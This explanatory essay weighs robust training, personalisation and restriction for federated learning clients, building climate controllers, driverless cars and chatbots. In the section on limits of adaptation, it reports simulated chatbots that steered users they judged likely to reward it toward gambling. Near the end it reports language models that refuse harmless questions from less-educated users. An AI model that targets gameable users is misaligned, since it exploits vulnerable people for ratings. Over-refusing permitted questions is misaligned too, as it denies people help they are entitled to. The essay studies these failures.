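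Single-number measures of fairness can miss a failure like FedBABU's. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) reports Jain's index, which is 1 when all clients have equal accuracy. On one medical dataset, the index is 0.945 for the shared model, 0.951 for Ditto and 0.958 for the paper's new method. But the index would still be 0.976 if nine clients had 90% accuracy and the tenth had 45%.

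### Checking whether a client gained

Giving each client a personal model can help most clients but still makes some worse off. *Motley* (2022) measured this for the simplest method, in which each client trains the shared model a little further on its own data. On handwriting, mean accuracy rose from 84.4% to 90.3%, but 5.2% of clients lost accuracy. On TED talks in English and Spanish, mean accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 16.2%, and 40% of clients lost accuracy.

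Chance accounts for some of these losses, because many clients had only a few test examples. But clients with few training examples also tended to lose the most. The setting with the best average accuracy was not the one that harmed the fewest clients, so a developer has to choose between maximising the average and minimising the number of clients harmed.

One safeguard is to let a client keep its personal model only if that model beats the shared one. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) describes how to do this before any user notices a change. Each phone sets aside part of its data, trains a personal model on the rest, and scores both models on the part set aside. It sends only the two sets of scores to the server, which plots how many phones gained or lost and sets the rules for accepting a personal model.

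How reliably a client can check whether personalisation helps depends on its data. In *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (2022), whether personalisation helped a given device depended on the random seed, and the paper recommends comparing the personalised and shared versions on the deployed model itself. Clients with too little data for a reliable comparison would normally keep the shared model. This is a sensible default, but it leaves an unusual client with little data using a model fitted mainly to others.

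### Moving a controller to a new building

The same problem arises in buildings, where there are fewer clients and feedback is slower. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) write in *Building2Building* that policies trained in one building rarely transfer to others, and they cite a review of more than a hundred field deployments that found inconsistent savings. They built 6,000 simulated buildings so that developers can train on many and test on new ones.

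Training in varied conditions seems to help a system transfer to new sites. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) moved simulated controllers between five cities. Those trained in New York and Beijing, where temperatures vary more, transferred best, and the one trained in Singapore transferred worst.

Most transfer methods still need a period of learning in the new building. According to *ADAPT* (2026), they also offer few guarantees when the weather or the building's internal heat goes beyond the range covered in training. A building's first heatwave may therefore be the first test of its controller under such conditions.

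Shieh and Fu (2026), in *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings*, reduced the blind period by starting their controller with a rough model of how each room warms and cools. They calculated the model from the floor plan, which a building's owner already knows. The controller then uses each room's temperature to correct the model every five minutes.

Each controller's score was a penalty for discomfort, energy cost and carbon. On six simulated buildings kept out of development, the proposed controller's penalty was 17% lower than a tuned rule-based controller's, and it was lower in every building. On two earlier sets of six buildings, it was 10% and 4% lower.

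Removing both the floor plan and the corrections raised the penalty by 20% to 42%. If the two effects had added up, the increase would have been only 5% to 10%, so either source makes up for most of what is lost without the other. The floor plan mattered most in the first days and the corrections in the weeks after.

These results come from simulated 30-day runs, and they were weaker in a second simulator. On one office floor in that simulator, the version that relied on the floor plan without corrections was the least stable tested, because its constants came from the first simulator. The penalty also ignored how cold an empty building got. When Shieh and Fu gave both controllers a 5°C frost target, the 4% margin shrank to 1.4%, and one building did very slightly worse than with the rule-based controller.

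### Language models that learn one person's preferences

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of predicting which of two replies a given user would prefer. In one dataset of eight simulated users, one user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A reward model trained on everyone's choices predicted this user's preferences poorly, but training a separate model for each user worked well for this user.

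A third approach learned shared patterns and individual differences together. It had the best average accuracy, up to 6% better than separate models, but it only partly captured the atypical user's preferences. A developer who picked a personalisation method for its average accuracy would therefore have picked one that served this user less well.

Using 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user, a meta-learning method performed nearly as well as models trained on about 100,000. Giving the new user the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the shared model. But even 30 comparisons is a lot to ask of a new chatbot user.

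Personalisation also lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning, by up to 20% for models fitted to individual users in the two synthetic datasets. Real people choosing between summaries of Reddit posts disagreed much less, so there was little to gain from personalisation, and scores barely fell. The percentages may not carry over to current chatbots, because the underlying model, Llama-2-7B, is old and the simulated users never contradicted themselves as real people do.

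### Limits on what a model may adapt

A model that can work out what a user needs can also work out what that user will reward. The simulated chatbots that encouraged gambling did so only with users they had recognised as likely to reward it, and better recognition would have made this targeting more precise.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, pair the benefits of personalised language models with their risks in this way. A more useful model may foster over-reliance, for example, and a more empathetic one may make people treat it as human. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control:

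1. States or international bodies set restrictions that nobody can switch off.
2. The company that provides the model adds its own limits and requirements.
3. Users adjust whatever remains to suit themselves.

Gârbacea (2026) defends a similar scheme in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. She accepts that personalisation could manipulate people or lock in their current values, but considers these risks manageable if the same safety constraints apply to everyone.

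Neither proposal has been tested on gameable users. Encouraging an adult to place a legal bet breaks no law, so the first tier may not cover it, and the provider would have to write the rule. A provider could let the model adapt its tone, length and vocabulary to the user but not the standard of its advice. Someone would still have to check conversations with the users at risk. Deleting sensitive details from the model's memory wouldn't be enough, since one simulated model could target people using only their favourite colour.

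Strict limits can also hurt minorities. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), a paper on adjusting a model's sensitivity to toxic language, warns that overly cautious settings can suppress dialect, identity terms and reclaimed slurs, and that overly permissive ones can be used to weaken safeguards.

### Declining to serve some clients

In the ten-client example, policy A gives nine clients 10 each and the tenth −20. If the developer can identify the tenth client in advance and declines to serve it, that client gets 0, the same as without the system. The mean rises from 7 to 9, and nobody is worse off than under A.

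The tenth client would still prefer policy B, which gives everyone 6. With the tenth client excluded, CVaR is 10 − 1/α, which is below 6 when α is less than 0.25. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off tenth should therefore choose B over exclusion, although exclusion has a much higher average.

Exclusion works less well when the screening makes mistakes. Suppose it excludes 90% of the clients that A would harm but also 10% of the others. If ten of 100 clients are at risk, it excludes nine of them and nine clients who would have done well. The mean still rises from 7 to 7.9. If only one client in a hundred is at risk, 92% of those excluded would have done well, and the mean falls from 9.7 to about 8.9.

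### Roads, plants and conversations

An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the range of conditions in which it is approved to drive. It may specify streets, speeds, hours and weather. The operator refuses trips outside this range, and if the weather moves outside it during a trip, the car has to find a safe place to stop or hand control to a person. Waymo narrowed its range after its 2026 recalls over standing water and freeway construction zones.

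People who travel in the excluded conditions lose the service, but they still travel. If a driverless car crashed three times as often on ice as on dry roads, but human drivers on ice crashed at five times the car's dry-road rate, closing the service on icy days would send passengers to the more dangerous option. The operator should compare the car with the passenger's alternative, not with its own record in good weather. Bystanders may need a different rule. Austin's schools wanted Waymo off the roads while children travelled, which would have protected the children but left passengers without the service during those hours.

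A cooling plant can fall back on its old rule-based controller. A monitoring program can hand control back when a sensor fails, a temperature limit is broken or the learned controller's predictions drift too far from what happens. In the trials on two plants, the controllers swapped every day, which showed that the handover is practical.

A plant that always runs on its old controller is no worse off, apart from the cost of installation, but it gets no savings. It may never get any, because the new controller can learn so little from the old one's records. Monitoring also has to continue after a good start. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* warns that reported savings of 25% to 50% may be over-optimistic if controllers drift, equipment wears or occupants change their habits.

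Restricting a chatbot means having it decline a request or refer the person to a crisis line, a doctor or a human adviser. The chatbot must recognise which conversations call for this, which is hard when so few users are in danger. A refusal is also less neutral than handing a plant back to its old controller, because a person in distress may have nobody else to ask. Chatbots can also refuse the wrong people. Language models have refused harmless factual questions more often when users had weaker English or less education.

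### Rolling out client by client

A developer that can't tell in advance which clients will fare badly can start with a few and expand only if they do well. Suppose a system would harm ten of a company's 1,000 clients. If the company launches to ten clients, then to 100 more, and pauses whenever a client does worse than before, it has a 69% chance of finding the problem among those 110, usually after harming only one or two. In the other 31% of cases, it sees nothing wrong and launches to everyone else, harming all ten.

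The rule also has to allow for bad luck. If a well-served client has a 2% chance of looking badly served in its trial month, a rollout to 100 such clients has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. A pause should therefore lead to more measurements at that client rather than automatic cancellation, and the old system should be put back in the meantime if the harm could be serious.

The order in which clients join matters as much as their number. Companies tend to begin with willing, well-equipped sites, so the difficult ones join only after the rule has been relaxed. Starting with a varied group reveals problems sooner, though it exposes some difficult clients to them earlier. Clients late in the queue have to wait for any benefit, and if the rollout stops for good, those who would have done well never receive it.

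### When each remedy suits

| Situation | Robust training | Adaptation | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cautious policy works for everyone | Suits | Adds little | Unnecessary |
| Clients need opposite things | Only a compromise | Suits, if each client has enough data | Leaves one side unserved |
| The first mistake does serious harm | Suits, if a safe policy exists | Too late on its own | Suits, if the danger is visible beforehand |
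| A client has little data | Suits, if training covered similar clients | Unreliable | Suits, if there is a good alternative |
| No policy serves the client well | Wastes training on it | Doesn't help | Suits |
| The client rewards harmful behaviour | Needs a measure other than ratings | Can make it worse | Suits, if someone can detect the harm |

A cooling plant can use all three, with robust training in simulation before installation, adaptation once readings arrive and the old controller as a backup. It should rely mainly on adaptation, because its mistakes can usually be reversed and it has plenty of data. A car entering a snowstorm has little time to adapt and can't safely learn by making mistakes, which favours robust training and a strict limit on where it drives. With a chatbot, the better choice varies by topic. There is little risk in letting the model adapt to how someone likes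 a recipe explained, but when the same person asks whether to stop taking their medication, the model's standard of care shouldn't depend on which answer they would reward.
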